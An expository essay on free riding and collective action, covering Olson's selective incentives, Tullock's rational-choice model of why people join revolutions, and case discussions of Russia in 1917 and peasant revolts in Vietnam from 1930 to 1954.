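# Selective Incentives, Free Riding and the Paradox of Revolution

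## Why large groups may fail to act on a shared interest

The free-rider problem is that a group can struggle to obtain something all its members want when each can enjoy it without contributing. Social scientists and philosophers use it to study taxation, trade unions, pollution and military alliances. It also applies to revolt, because people who stay at home share in the results of a successful uprising. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) traces the theory of free riding in revolts to two economists, Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock. Olson supplied the general argument in a book mostly about unions and lobbies.

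The shared benefit is what economists call a public good. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined this as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. The same good can therefore be public for one group and private for another. A parade is a public good to people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good to those who must buy a seat in the stands. The definition does not specify whether one person's enjoyment leaves less for others, and the later dispute over Olson's argument depends on that question.

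Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. If nobody contributes, the good is never produced, so nobody can free ride. The idea long predates Olson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* finds a clear statement of it in David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

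Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Many political scientists of his day had assumed that they would. His example was the state, which can draw on patriotism and often on a shared language or religion, and which supplies the law and order on which all business depends. Yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

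### One member's calculation

Olson began with a single person deciding whether to buy the good for the whole group. Let *V* be the good's value to the group, *F* the fraction of that value this person receives, and *C* the cost. The person's own gain is *F* × *V*, so paying alone makes sense only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, which means *F* must be greater than *C*/*V*.

Suppose a good costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the group. A member gains by paying for it alone if their share of the benefit is more than 100/1,000, or a tenth. A member with a 20% share gets 200 in benefit, pays 100 and comes out 100 ahead, even though everyone else gets the good for nothing. If 1,000 members share the same benefit equally, each gets only 1, so none will pay 100 for the good.

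Each member would gain 1 from the whole good, but an equal share of the cost, 0.10, buys at most a thousandth of it. That thousandth is worth 1 to the whole group and only 0.001 to the person who paid. Each member is therefore better off keeping the money, whatever the other 999 do.

Even the member with the 20% share will stop buying the good too soon. If another unit would cost 300 and bring the group 1,000 in benefits, that member would get only 200 of them and would not buy it, so the group would lose a net gain of 700. Olson concluded that small groups usually get less of a public good than would be best for them. He also observed that the member with the most at stake pays most of the cost, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

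From this calculation Olson derived three types of group:

- A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough to pay for the good alone, as the member with a 20% share does. The good will probably appear, and the group needs no organisation to get it.
- An intermediate group has no such member, but is small enough for people to notice who contributes. Take twenty equal members, each gaining 50. They could split the cost at 5 apiece. If one stops paying, the bill for the others rises to about 5.26, and they may stop as well. Foreseeing this, the first member may keep paying, or may not. Olson thought theory could not settle the outcome.
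- A latent group is so large that nobody notices one member's contribution. With 1,000 equal members, one person's withdrawal raises everyone else's bill from 0.10 to 0.1001. Nobody reacts, so fear of setting off a collapse gives no one a reason to pay.

The number of people in a group is only a rough guide to which of Olson's types it belongs to. A thousand people form a privileged group if one of them has a fifth of the total stake. Olson still expected larger groups to do worse in general. As a group grows, each member's share shrinks, a small subset of members becomes less likely to find the effort worthwhile, and reaching an agreement takes more resources.

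He also claimed that the result does not depend on selfishness. Even an unselfish farmer, he argued, would not cut production to raise prices for other farmers, because the effect would be imperceptible. He compared such a sacrifice to fighting a flood with a pail. This argument is weaker than the rest of his case. In the example above, a contribution of 0.10 from one of the thousand members produces total benefits of 1, so someone who cares about the total has a good reason to give, even though no single person would feel the difference.

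### Selective incentives

Latent groups do sometimes act, and Olson explained this with selective incentives, which are private rewards for people who contribute (positive incentives) or penalties for those who do not (negative incentives). To work, the incentive must outweigh the person's share of the cost.

Trade unions were Olson's main example. Every worker in the bargaining unit gets the higher wages and shorter hours a union wins, whether or not they joined. Strikers earn nothing during a strike, while anyone who crosses the picket line is still paid, perhaps at a better rate. Olson held that large national unions survived chiefly because they made membership a condition of employment, and he attributed much of the violence on picket lines to the same need for coercion. Some unions also offered positive incentives. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid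 its members sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. American railway unions sold accident insurance to men whom many commercial insurers would not cover.

Olson's best evidence came from union votes and meetings. For some years American law required a secret vote before a union could make membership compulsory. In the first four months unions won all but four of 664 such votes, with more than 90% of employees in favour. Yet in a study of union locals, where attending meetings was optional, attendance was frequently below 5%. Members of one machinists' district still wanted others to attend. Only 29% were satisfied with the turnout, and members told interviewers that attendance had dropped badly once the union stopped fining absentees.

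Professional associations relied on a similar mixture. Many American states required every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar association. The American Medical Association depended less on compulsion and more on services, such as help in defending malpractice suits, educational conventions and a medical journal that 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Olson called the political power of such bodies a by-product, because people join for the private services and their dues then pay for lobbying that none of them would have financed for its own sake. University teachers got their journals from learned societies that did no lobbying, and he thought this was the most likely reason their association never had comparable influence.

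Compulsion cannot explain how a union starts, because only an existing organisation can compel anyone to join. The first-mover problem is to explain why anyone takes on the early burden of founding the organisation that later provides selective incentives. Olson's solution was historical: unions began as small local bodies in trades such as printing, shoemaking and building, and only later enforced membership and spread.

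Friendship and reputation can also serve as selective incentives, since people can shun a shirker and honour a contributor. Olson thought this pressure worked only in small groups. He argued that members of a large group cannot all know one another, so most of them lose no friends by holding back, and that there is little point in punishing one person's failure to help when it changes nothing. He observed that the farmer who grows the most usually has the highest standing in the district, even though he does the most to push down the price for the others. The important exception he allowed was a large group made up of small ones, such as a national union with local branches, which can draw on the social pressure inside each branch.

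It is harder to decide whether moral feeling counts as a selective incentive. Lecture notes by the sociologist Oliver (2004) use a classification that goes back to the political scientist James Q. Wilson: material incentives such as pay, solidary ones such as respect and company, and purposive ones, meaning the inner sense of having done right. Olson accepted that guilt could in principle act as a selective incentive, because it troubles only the person who failed to help. He did not use it in any of his cases, partly because he thought that nobody can prove another person's motive and that a theory resting on such motives might be untestable. The worry is reasonable, because if the satisfaction of taking part always counts as a private reward, every participant can be said to have had one, and the theory rules nothing out.

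### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to state the problem. Suppose that for Hume's two neighbours, a day's digging costs the digger 3 and dries enough land to be worth 2 to each man. In each cell below, the first number is neighbour A's net gain and the second is neighbour B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B digs | B stays home |
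|---|---|---|
| A digs | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A stays home | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B digs, A gets 2 by staying home and 1 by digging. If B stays home, A gets 0 by staying home and −1 by digging. So A stays home either way, B reasons the same way, and both get 0, though each would get 1 if both dug. Trust does not help, because A still does better by staying home even when certain that B will dig.

Now change one fact. The ditch is useless until both have dug, and the finished ditch is worth 4 to each.

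| Assurance game | B digs | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A digs | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A stays home | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Here A does best by digging if B digs, and by staying home if B stays home. A gains nothing by free riding, and the obstacle is doubt about whether B will dig. With these numbers, A should dig if the chance that B will dig is above three in four. A credible promise to dig could solve this problem, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only an outside reward or penalty would.

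An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* follows the political theorist Russell Hardin in treating Olson's large group as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. But Hovi (1986) argued in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* that some public-goods problems have the structure of other games, including a variant of the assurance game. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example of policing, a person may prefer not to pay for a police force that millions already fund, but may gladly join a local patrol if there is no force at all. This is a free-rider problem but not a prisoner's dilemma, because the person's best choice depends on what others do.

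### Does size itself do the damage?

The running example assumes that the group's total gain stays at 1,000 however many people divide it. This suits a sum of money, but a bridge or a change in the law can be worth as much to each person however many others benefit. Suppose each member gains 200 regardless of the group's size. As the group grows, *F* falls but *V* rises in proportion, so *F* × *V* stays at 200. A member of a group of a million would still find it worth paying 100.

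Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, was among the first to make this objection, and Hardin developed it at length in 1982. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, stated it most plainly. Olson is right if the cost rises in proportion to the number who share the good. In their example, the members of a university department share its computer terminals. A $500 terminal improves the buyer's own access by a tenth among 10 colleagues but by a hundredth among 100, so the buyer would have to value full access at over $5,000 in the smaller department and over $50,000 in the larger one. The result reverses if the cost is fixed. For example, lobbying for a tax exemption may take the same effort whether one company benefits or a thousand.

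A larger group is then more likely to include someone willing to pay. Suppose one person in a hundred has both the interest and the money to buy the good for everyone. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for a group of 10, about 60% for 100, and nearly 100% for 1,000.

The number of contributors needed can even fall as the group grows. Oliver and Marwell give the example of a $125 software package whose users are willing to contribute $5 each on average. If every user would give the same amount, 25 must contribute. If a few would give far more than the rest, 15 contributors are enough in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more big givers.

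Olson recognized that one member of a large group might gain enough from a good to provide it alone. In a footnote he called this case "logically conceivable, but surely empirically trivial", because he assumed that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member stands to gain. He added that such a group would still get far too little of the good. His assumption is often true, but a group's size alone does not guarantee a high cost or small individual stakes. Elsewhere in the book, Olson conceded that most of the goods he discussed could serve extra people at little extra cost, but he never worked out how this affected his claim about size.

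The evidence that Oliver and Marwell cite favours the critics, within limits. Research on the American riots of the 1960s found that disorder was more likely where the black population was larger, and a 1969 study found that the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations. But these studies count events, and a large campus can have more demonstrations even if a smaller fraction of its students attends. Oliver and Marwell make the same distinction about power cuts, when the electricity company gets more calls from a larger neighbourhood even if a smaller share of its households rings. A larger group may well be more likely to act even though each of its members is less likely to.

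Olson's claim is more defensible in a narrower form than "large groups fail". Where everyone's stake and means are equally small, people acting separately will not provide a costly public good, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. Those who do contribute will tend to give less than would be best for the group. When no single contribution makes enough difference to be worth making, people need another reason to contribute, and selective incentives may provide one. Oliver and Marwell accept most of this. They expect collective action to come from a few people who give a great deal, provided those people can find one another. They note that if people became acquainted at random, the five residents of a large city willing to give $1 million each to a geology museum would probably never meet.

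## Tullock's calculation of who joins a revolution

In *The paradox of revolution*, Tullock (1971) applied Olson's reasoning to revolt and set out what one person stands to gain and lose by joining. A better government is a public good, but injury and prison mostly fall on the people who took part. The paradox is that revolts happen even though, by Tullock's calculation, people who weigh only costs and benefits should not join one for the public good it brings.

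### The model term by term

In Tullock's model, a person can join the revolt, fight for the government or do neither. Whether joining is better than staying home depends on seven quantities. The right-hand column gives illustrative amounts in an imaginary currency.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | Value of the public good to this person | 100,000 |
| *p* | Chance that the revolt wins if this person stays home | varies |
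| *d* | Chance of being decisive, meaning how much this person's help adds to *p* | one in a million |
| *R* | Private reward for joining, if the revolt wins | 50,000 |
| *P* | Punishment for joining, if the revolt loses | 20,000 |
| *I* | Expected cost of injury (its likelihood times its severity) | 1,500 |
| *E* | Entertainment value of taking part | 500 |

A person who stays home still enjoys the public good if the revolt wins without them, which is worth *p* × *G* on average. A person who joins raises the chance of victory to *p* + *d*, and expects:

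(*p* + *d*) × (*G* + *R*) − (1 − *p* − *d*) × *P* − *I* + *E*

Subtracting the payoff of staying home leaves the gain from joining:

*d* × *G* + (*p* + *d*) × *R* − (1 − *p* − *d*) × *P* − *I* + *E*

The large term *p* × *G* has disappeared because the person gets that much whether or not they join. The public good is now multiplied only by *d*, which is close to zero for an ordinary citizen of a large country. The private reward is multiplied by the whole chance of victory because only people who joined can collect it.

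Courtois and colleagues reach the same result with a simpler version that leaves out private rewards and combines the dangers into a single expected cost, *C*. The person then faces one of three situations.

| | Revolt wins easily | Sides are evenly matched | Government wins easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | *G* − *C* | *G* − *C* | −*C* |
| Stays home | *G* | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from joining | −*C* | *G* − *C* | −*C* |

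Joining brings the person the public good only in the middle column, where one more rebel decides whether the revolution succeeds. If the chance of that situation is *d*, the average gain from joining is *d* × *G* − *C*. With the figures above, *d* × *G* is 100,000 divided by a million, or 0.10, which any realistic risk of prison or injury would outweigh.

### When joining pays

The full model includes the private reward, so a rebel can gain by joining. With the example's figures, the gain from joining is almost exactly 70,000 × *p* − 21,000, where *p* is the rebel's estimate of the chance of victory. This is positive only if *p* is above about 30%. At 50% a rebel expects to gain 14,000, and at 10% to lose 14,000.

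Suppose the revolution would bring a government twice as good, so that *G* rises to 200,000. The gain from joining rises by 0.10, and the break-even chance falls by about 0.00014 of a percentage point. Doubling the private reward instead lowers the break-even chance from 30% to 17.5%.

Without any private reward, joining leaves a person worse off whatever the odds of victory. Even if victory is certain, the rebel escapes punishment but still faces an injury cost of 1,500 in return for excitement worth 500. At even odds, the public good would have to be worth about 11 billion to this one person for joining to make sense.

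These results depend on the assumption that people count only their own share of the public good. In *Protest Puzzles*, Shadmehr keeps the rest of Tullock's reasoning but assumes that citizens also value each other's gains, whose total grows with the population.

### Fighting for the government

The ruler can offer private rewards too. Let *D* be the reward for defending the government if it survives, and *S* the penalty that victorious rebels impose on its defenders. The gain from fighting for the government, compared with staying home, is:

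−*d* × *G* + (1 − *p* + *d*) × *D* − (*p* − *d*) × *S* − *I* + *E*

The first term is −0.10 because this person wants the revolution to succeed but is helping to prevent it. If *D* is 50,000, *S* is 20,000 and the other figures stay the same, the gain is about 49,000 − 70,000 × *p*, which is positive whenever the revolt's chance of success is below 70%.

| Chance that the revolt wins | Gain from joining it | Gain from fighting for the government |
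|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7,000 | 35,000 |
| 40% | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| 60% | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| 80% | 35,000 | −7,000 |

When both sides offer the same terms, people do best by backing the likely winner, whichever side they prefer. Someone who hates the regime will fight for it if they think the revolt has a 40% chance of succeeding.

A ruler who doubles the reward for loyalty to 100,000 raises the point at which people change sides from 50% to about 63%. Adding 50,000 to the punishment for rebels raises it by the same amount. But harsher punishment only keeps people at home, while a larger reward also gets them to fight for the ruler. Both incentives weaken as the revolt becomes more likely to succeed, because a ruler who has fallen can neither pay supporters nor punish rebels.

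### Misery and insiders

Tullock inferred that a population's misery does not predict revolt. A cruel or corrupt government makes *G* larger, but *G* hardly affects the decision to join. He thought participants ignore the public good because they barely affect it, and that histories of revolution concentrate on oppression and ideals because historians will never receive the private rewards and so overlook them. That explanation might account for a bias in the histories, but it isn't evidence about what the participants wanted.

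Misery could still matter by changing the private costs and rewards of joining. Hungry people may have less to lose, or may value a given reward more. Cartwright, Delorme and Wood (1985), in *The by-product theory of revolution*, looked for economic causes of revolution in 54 Asian and African countries between 1955 and 1975, and found that in Africa falling real incomes caused by inflation encouraged participation. They took this as support for Tullock, but the theory that hardship causes revolt predicts the same result. Their statistics also measured how long revolutions lasted, which reveals little about why anyone joined.

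Tullock's second inference was that most overthrows come from inside the government, from people who expect office. In the model, insiders have more reason to join than ordinary citizens do. A general who changes sides may expect a ministry, and rebels can credibly promise ministries to a few people but not to a million. An insider is also far more likely to affect the outcome. Suppose that a commander of the palace guard can raise the revolt's chance of success from 20% to 40%. With the other figures unchanged, an ordinary citizen who joins when the chance is 20% expects to lose 7,000, while the commander expects to gain 27,000. Even without a private reward, the commander would expect to gain 7,000, and so could turn the conspirators into what Olson called a privileged group.

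Tullock also thought that most ordinary people should stay out of the fight, but that officials who stayed neutral risked punishment by whichever side won. If neutrality lowers an official's payoff by 10,000, joining the revolt becomes better than staying neutral once the revolt's chance of success passes about 16%, rather than 30%.

Rulers therefore have most to fear from the people around them. They try to prevent plots by forbidding any talk of their removal, so that a discontented lieutenant doesn't find out how many colleagues feel the same way. Tullock thought crowds were much less dangerous. In 1987 he wrote that a popular revolt would not succeed if the police and army were reasonably efficient and willing to kill.

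### How a crowd can still matter

Also in 1987, Tullock wrote that he thought domestic uprisings were unlikely to overthrow the governments of eastern Europe. Two years later the Berlin Wall came down and communist governments collapsed across the region, with large crowds in the streets. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, rebuilt the theory to find out where it had gone wrong.

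In Apolte's version, each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do. As more members of a discontented group turn against the ruler, the ruler becomes less likely to survive and punish them, so others find it safer to follow. Disloyalty spreads to everyone if it exceeds a critical share of the group, and dies out if it falls short. That share depends partly on which kind of benefit people want. Those who want office get nothing unless the ruler falls, while others get satisfaction from expressing their anger or being present at a historic moment, whatever happens to the ruler.

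Suppose the ruler is certain to survive if nobody defects, and punishment weighs twice as heavily on the most cautious member of the group as on the boldest. If the benefit is worth half the punishment that the boldest member fears, the critical share in Apolte's equations is about 78% for people who want office and 71% for people who want to express themselves. Halving the punishment lowers the critical share to about 62% for those who want office. For those who want to express themselves, it falls to zero, so their protest can start with almost nobody and keep growing.

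Tullock had recognised this second motive but played it down. He wrote in 1971 that people "are willing to take some risks for the fun of it", but not severe ones, and he thought entertainment mattered mainly in the student protests of the time. Apolte replies that protest is not always very dangerous. When people no longer expect the police to shoot, even a weak motive can draw large crowds, and the regime may fall even though no one protested in order to bring it down.

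A crowd in the square does not remove a ruler by itself, so Apolte added a general who must decide whether to stay loyal. Suppose the general has a 60% chance of keeping the post under the present ruler. Under a challenger, the chance is 80% if the challenger calms the crowds and 30% if the protests continue. The general should change sides only if the challenger has a better than 60% chance of calming them. Protests matter because the troops may refuse an order to fire. As in Tullock's theory, insiders still make the decision, but the crowd can now change what they prefer.

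Apolte agrees with Tullock that the depth of a population's misery does not determine the chance of revolt. He accepts that some deprivation is necessary, but argues that how deprived a group is has no effect on whether it passes its critical share. His model does not establish this. If worse government makes people angrier, and angrier people get more satisfaction from protesting, the critical share should fall as conditions get worse. Apolte avoids that conclusion by assuming that satisfaction from protesting is only loosely related to how bad the government is.

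### Russia in 1917

Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton (2023), in *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution*, used Tullock's theory to explain why the Bolsheviks took power in October 1917. They call it a by-product theory because people produce the public good while pursuing private gains. They also drew on the economist Morris Silver, who argued in 1974 that revolutionaries tend to come from the educated middle class. Professionals and clerks could hope to run a new government, whereas peasants had little chance of office and aristocrats had too much to lose.

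Dempster and colleagues argue that if bad conditions cause revolutions, the risk of one in Russia should have been falling. The economy was modernising, and government debt fell sharply as a share of national income between 1894 and 1913. In 1904 the richest 1% of households earned 8,242 roubles on average and the poorest 40% earned 326, but this gap was moderate by the standards of the time and had been narrowing. The middle class was also growing. The 1897 census counted only 5% of Russians in trades and professions, but that was nearly seven million people.

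The tsar's concessions also fit the theory. After troops fired on demonstrators in January 1905 and a general strike paralysed the country, Nicholas II granted civil liberties and an elected assembly. Dempster and colleagues think this encouraged further revolt by showing that protest brought results and the regime was weak. The First World War then killed many of the loyal officers who might have defended the regime.

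The weak point is the timing, because most of the improvement came before 1914. Dempster and colleagues themselves describe how the war reversed it, bringing hunger, inflation and fuel shortages. Someone who believes misery causes revolution would also have expected trouble in 1917. The argument about the middle class has a similar problem, because workers' strikes began the revolution in February and armed workers and soldiers carried out the October rising. A growing middle class may have supplied leaders, but it does not explain why the workers and soldiers took the risk.

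Dempster and colleagues also don't show what the participants expected to receive. Their best example of a rational revolutionary is Lenin, who did eventually gain power. But Courtois and colleagues point out that in January 1917 Lenin told young workers in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles. A speech is weak evidence of his private hopes, but this one gives no sign that he was counting on office.

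Some of the predictions are also hard to disprove. Dempster and colleagues say that reforms encourage revolt, but that generous enough reforms might have satisfied potential revolutionaries. They say that violence against protesters can unite people against the regime, while arresting leaders can deter them. All of this may be true, but predicting a revolt requires knowing beforehand which effect will be larger.

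### Can anything count as a reward?

Silver also replaced Tullock's entertainment value with what he called "psychic income", which made the model still harder to refute. Psychic income includes a taste for adventure, conspiracy and violence, but also a sense of duty to one's class, country, God or fellow revolutionaries. The model can therefore account for rebels who expect no office and run serious risks.

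The philosopher Brian Barry had already criticised such a move in *Sociologists, Economists, and Democracy* (1970), warning that economic theories can come to explain everything "merely by redescribing it". If an organisation survives, for example, one can always say that it must have offered selective incentives.

In the worked example, someone who expects no private reward and gives the revolt a 20% chance of success has an expected punishment of 16,000 and an expected injury of 1,500, so they should join only if taking part is worth at least 17,500 in itself. Silver can explain either choice afterwards by saying that their psychic income was above 17,500 if they joined or below it if they stayed home, but neither explanation would have helped anyone predict the choice.

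Barry's objection is decisive against explanations of that kind but less damaging to Tullock's original theory, which makes two claims that observers can check. Tullock said that entertainment would not persuade many people to take severe risks, and that serious rebels would expect private rewards. Wintrobe (2003), in *Rational Revolutions*, notes that revolutions such as those of 1989 drew mass participation, although nobody to his knowledge has suggested that mass selective incentives produced it. He also quotes Thompson, who surveyed research on East Germany in 1996 and wrote that, without added beliefs and moral motives, the rational choice theory of revolution is "not only falsifiable, it has been falsified". If Thompson is right, Silver's additions rescue the theory by giving up the claim that made it interesting. Shadmehr similarly argues that later models that rely on psychological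 rewards don't solve Tullock's paradox but imply that there never was one.

Psychic income can still be part of a theory that evidence could refute. Researchers would have to name the reward, measure it before they know who joins, and measure it the same way among people who stayed home. If a sense of duty is equally strong in both groups, it does not explain why only one group took part. Asking rebels afterwards why they joined is not enough, since people can adopt the cause's ideals after joining.

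Different motives should also lead to different behaviour. In the worked example, if the chance of victory falls from 60% to 40%, a rebel who expects the private reward loses 14,000 in expected value, while a rebel with no such reward loses only 4,000, from the greater risk of punishment. People who want office should therefore join late, when victory looks likely, and leave quickly when it doesn't. People who act from duty should join earlier and be slower to leave, and those who come for the excitement should stay home once the shooting starts. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested that rebels may also experience the effort of the struggle as a benefit instead of a burden. If he was right, making participation less demanding could make it less attractive, which none of Tullock's terms predict.

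## Vietnam, 1930–1954: moral outrage, private benefits and organisers

In 1930 peasants in Nghe An and Ha Tinh, two poor provinces of central Vietnam, rose against French colonial rule. The political scientist James Scott later explained the revolt by arguing that rents and taxes had outraged the peasants' sense of justice. Samuel Popkin, another political scientist, disagreed. He thought, much as Tullock did, that misery explained little and that peasants acted once organisers had given them reason to.

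### The revolt of 1930–31

The unrest began with strikes. Duiker (1973), in *The Red Soviets of Nghe-Tinh*, cites a count of 10 strikes involving 600 workers in 1928 and 82 involving 27,000 in 1930. Many workers in Ben Thuy, an industrial district with a match factory and railway workshops, had relatives in the villages and went there to raise support.

*Chronology of the Events of the Nghe Tinh Soviets 1920 1936* (2020), a list drawn from French and Vietnamese records, shows how quickly the protests grew. Activists were handing out leaflets at pagodas by November 1929. On 30 April 1930, Communists formed three party cells in Nghe An. The next day, 1,000 demonstrators tried to occupy Ben Thuy, and 13 people died. At Hanh Lam, about 3,000 villagers burned the estate of a Vietnamese planter who had seized communal land and stopped them gathering firewood. When a police inspector led a military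 column there four days later, 500 people gathered and 20 died.

According to the Library of Congress's Country Studies, demonstrators wanted the government to suspend the personal tax and wanted wealthy landowners to return village land. When officials ignored them, crowds looted and burned government buildings, manor houses and markets, and destroyed tax rolls. Local officials fled, and some villages elected committees called soviets, which annulled taxes, lowered rents and gave surplus rice to the needy. On 9 September French planes bombed a column of thousands of peasants marching on the provincial capital. The French had restored control by mid-1931, after arresting more than 1,000 people and executing 80.

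### Scott's moral economy

In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), Scott argued that peasants cared more about getting through the worst year than about their average income, because one bad harvest could starve a family that grew barely enough to eat. They therefore judged a rent or tax by what it left them to live on.

Suppose a family needs 30 sacks of rice a year and harvests 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one. If the landlord takes half, the family keeps 50 sacks in a good year and 30 in a bad one. If he takes a fixed rent of 35 sacks, it keeps 65 or 25. When good and bad years are equally common, the fixed rent takes less on average, 35 sacks rather than 40, but the family goes hungry in every bad year. On Scott's account, peasants would therefore think the fixed rent unjust, and a flat tax as well.

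The New York Review of Books summarises the history that Scott built on this idea. Before colonial rule, village councils leased communal land to families in trouble and made richer households pay more of the village's tax. Landlords asked for less rent after a poor harvest. The French then imposed a head tax and taxes on salt and alcohol, and richer villagers began using French courts to enforce fixed rents. Peasants also lost communal land and free access to forests. When depression and famine struck in 1930, taxes and rents did not fall with peasants' incomes. Scott argued that peasants rebelled because this violated a right to subsistence, and not simply because they were hungry.

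*Moral Economy in Its Place* argues that the phrase "moral economy" was never essential to Scott's theory, but was a convenient label that he easily dropped later. Scott wanted a theory that followed peasants' actual beliefs about fairness, and he expected their view of the elite's legitimacy to change sharply once their subsistence was threatened.

The events of 1930 fit this well. The crowds targeted a tax office, the tax rolls and a planter who had taken communal land, and the soviets shared out rice. But people who stayed at home also benefited once the tax rolls had burned, so a shared grievance does not explain why any one person marched. According to Understanding Society's *Subsistence ethic as a causal factor* (2009), Scott holds that a society's shared values help cause its political behaviour. That leaves out a step between the shared value and the individual's decision. Peasants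 might have felt personally obliged to march, or feared that their neighbours would shun them if they didn't. The second is quite possible in a village, and Olson would have counted it as a selective incentive.

### Popkin's reply

Popkin did fieldwork in Vietnam between 1966 and 1970 and published *The Rational Peasant* in 1979. In a passage that Cochrane quotes in *The Rational Peasant (1979) Popkin*, Popkin argued against Scott that peasant movements had tried to remake the old institutions rather than restore them, that threats to subsistence had no clear relationship to collective protest, and that the risk to each participant mattered, not the threat to peasants as a class.

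He also doubted that the old villages had been so generous, because peasants who calculated the costs and benefits of every farming decision would hardly have handed their surplus to elders who might keep it. They insured themselves by having children and keeping animals, while village notables used the communal land to enrich themselves and sometimes expelled the destitute as outsiders. The New York Review of Books warns that the evidence on precolonial villages is sparse and unreliable, which is a problem for both authors. This matters less to Scott's explanation of the revolt, which requires only that the peasants of 1930 believed they had a right to subsistence, whether or not their grandparents' villages had honoured it.

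Courtois and colleagues quote Popkin's comparison of two famines in the same area. The famine around 1900 was worse than the one in 1930 and killed thirty thousand people, but it did not cause widespread protest. Popkin concluded that the difference in 1930 was organisation. By then the area had more than 300 Communists, some of whom had trained in Thailand, China or Russia.

The comparison is good evidence that hunger alone does not produce revolt, but weaker evidence against Scott, whose theory concerns unjust claims on a harvest more than its size. It also covers only two cases, which differed in more than the number of Communists. By 1930 the peasants had lived through another three decades of colonial rule, and a world depression and a wave of strikes were under way. A better test would compare equally hungry villages in 1930, some with a party cell and some without.

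The order of events partly supports Popkin, since the leaflets and the first cells came before the big protests. But French sources counted about 300 Communist activists in the two provinces in midsummer and 1,800 a few months later, so the revolt also produced organisers.

It is also unclear whether these organisers succeeded by handing out private benefits. Courtois and colleagues say they did, whereas Popkin himself emphasised "communication and coordination". In an assurance game, those may be enough. A villager who is willing to march if others do needs to know the day, the place and which other villages are coming, and an activist can provide this information with leaflets. At Hanh Lam, one person died for every 25 who gathered. A private reward would have had to be large to make up for that risk, and a party that had been organising in the province for only a few months probably had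 little to give.

Lichbach (1994), in *What Makes Rational Peasants Revolutionary?*, points out that looting rewards the looter, whereas burning tax records also benefits taxpayers who took no part. A crowd driven by selective incentives should therefore loot more than it burns, and loot first. The crowds of 1930 both looted and burned. One attacked the prison at Thanh Chuong and burned its archives, which is hard to explain by private gain.

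Fear may also have played a part. The Nghe-Tinh Soviets chronology lists several assassinations and suspected arson at the homes of village officials. This could help explain why, as Country Studies reports, some village notables joined the revolt or refused to suppress it. The entries do not show that ordinary villagers joined for the same reason.

### What the organisers offered

Popkin's evidence about private benefits is stronger for the following two decades, when several movements competed for the peasants' support. He called their leaders political entrepreneurs, people who take on the burden of organising others in return for money, office, influence or the success of their cause. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Oran Young had developed the theory in 1971, defining such a leader as anyone who "acts to provide a collective good without providing all the resources himself".

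Suppose an organiser offers to represent peasants in court against their landlords. Five hundred households pay 2 each because only members get help. The cases cost 600, leaving the organiser 400 to live on or spend on a campaign for independence. This is Olson's by-product theory with the addition of an organiser who gains by setting up the arrangement.

Catholic priests won converts partly by offering a European education. The Cao Dai, a religious sect, had a welfare branch, an army and more than eleven thousand posts to fill. The Hoa Hao, a Buddhist movement, gathered around a charismatic monk who preached simplicity and liberation. The Communists worked mainly through the Viet Minh. Ho Chi Minh formed it in May 1941 as a broad nationalist organisation, according to EBSCO's *Ho Chi Minh Organizes the Viet Minh*.

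Courtois and colleagues list the help that these movements reserved for people who joined, including representation in court, contacts in the administration, lower rents and sometimes the removal of a landlord. But where the Viet Minh controlled the countryside during the war against the French, it also provided benefits to whole villages.

| Benefit | Who received it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Help in court against a landlord | Members | Private |
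| Contacts in the administration | Members | Private |
| Care for a fighter's family | Families of full-time recruits | Private |
| Lower rents | Members, or all tenants where a movement ran the village | Private or public |
| Literacy classes | The whole village | Public within the village |
| Return of communal land | The whole village | Public within the village |
| Security | The whole village | Public within the village |

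Organisers could have denied people land and schooling, so these are not public goods by nature. The Viet Minh chose to provide them to everyone. It even kept some villagers out of the market until they had learned the day's new words, but that was a penalty for skipping lessons, not for refusing to fight.

Courtois and colleagues conclude that these public benefits mattered at least as much as the private ones. Popkin, too, wrote that the programmes were essential to building the Viet Minh's armed forces. Yet a family kept its place in the literacy class whether or not its son enlisted, so the classes could make the Viet Minh popular without giving anyone a reason to fight for it.

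Public benefits may have helped recruitment indirectly. People who had seen land distributed honestly had reason to trust the Viet Minh not to waste or steal what they gave it. Popkin thought the Viet Minh recruited more people than its rivals because it convinced peasants that their contributions would do the most good there. The leaders of all these movements also lived simply, which made their promises easier to believe. Care for recruits' families removed one of the main private deterrents to enlisting.

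Private interest could also turn peasants against the Viet Minh. Some wanted to resume trading with the French and bitterly resented the Viet Minh's efforts to stop them.

### Making each contribution count

Popkin accepted that some people joined out of conscience and needed no private reward. He thought others joined because they believed their own contribution would make a difference, perhaps by encouraging more people to follow. An organiser could make this belief more accurate by splitting a large goal into small pieces, all of them necessary, and making each person responsible for one.

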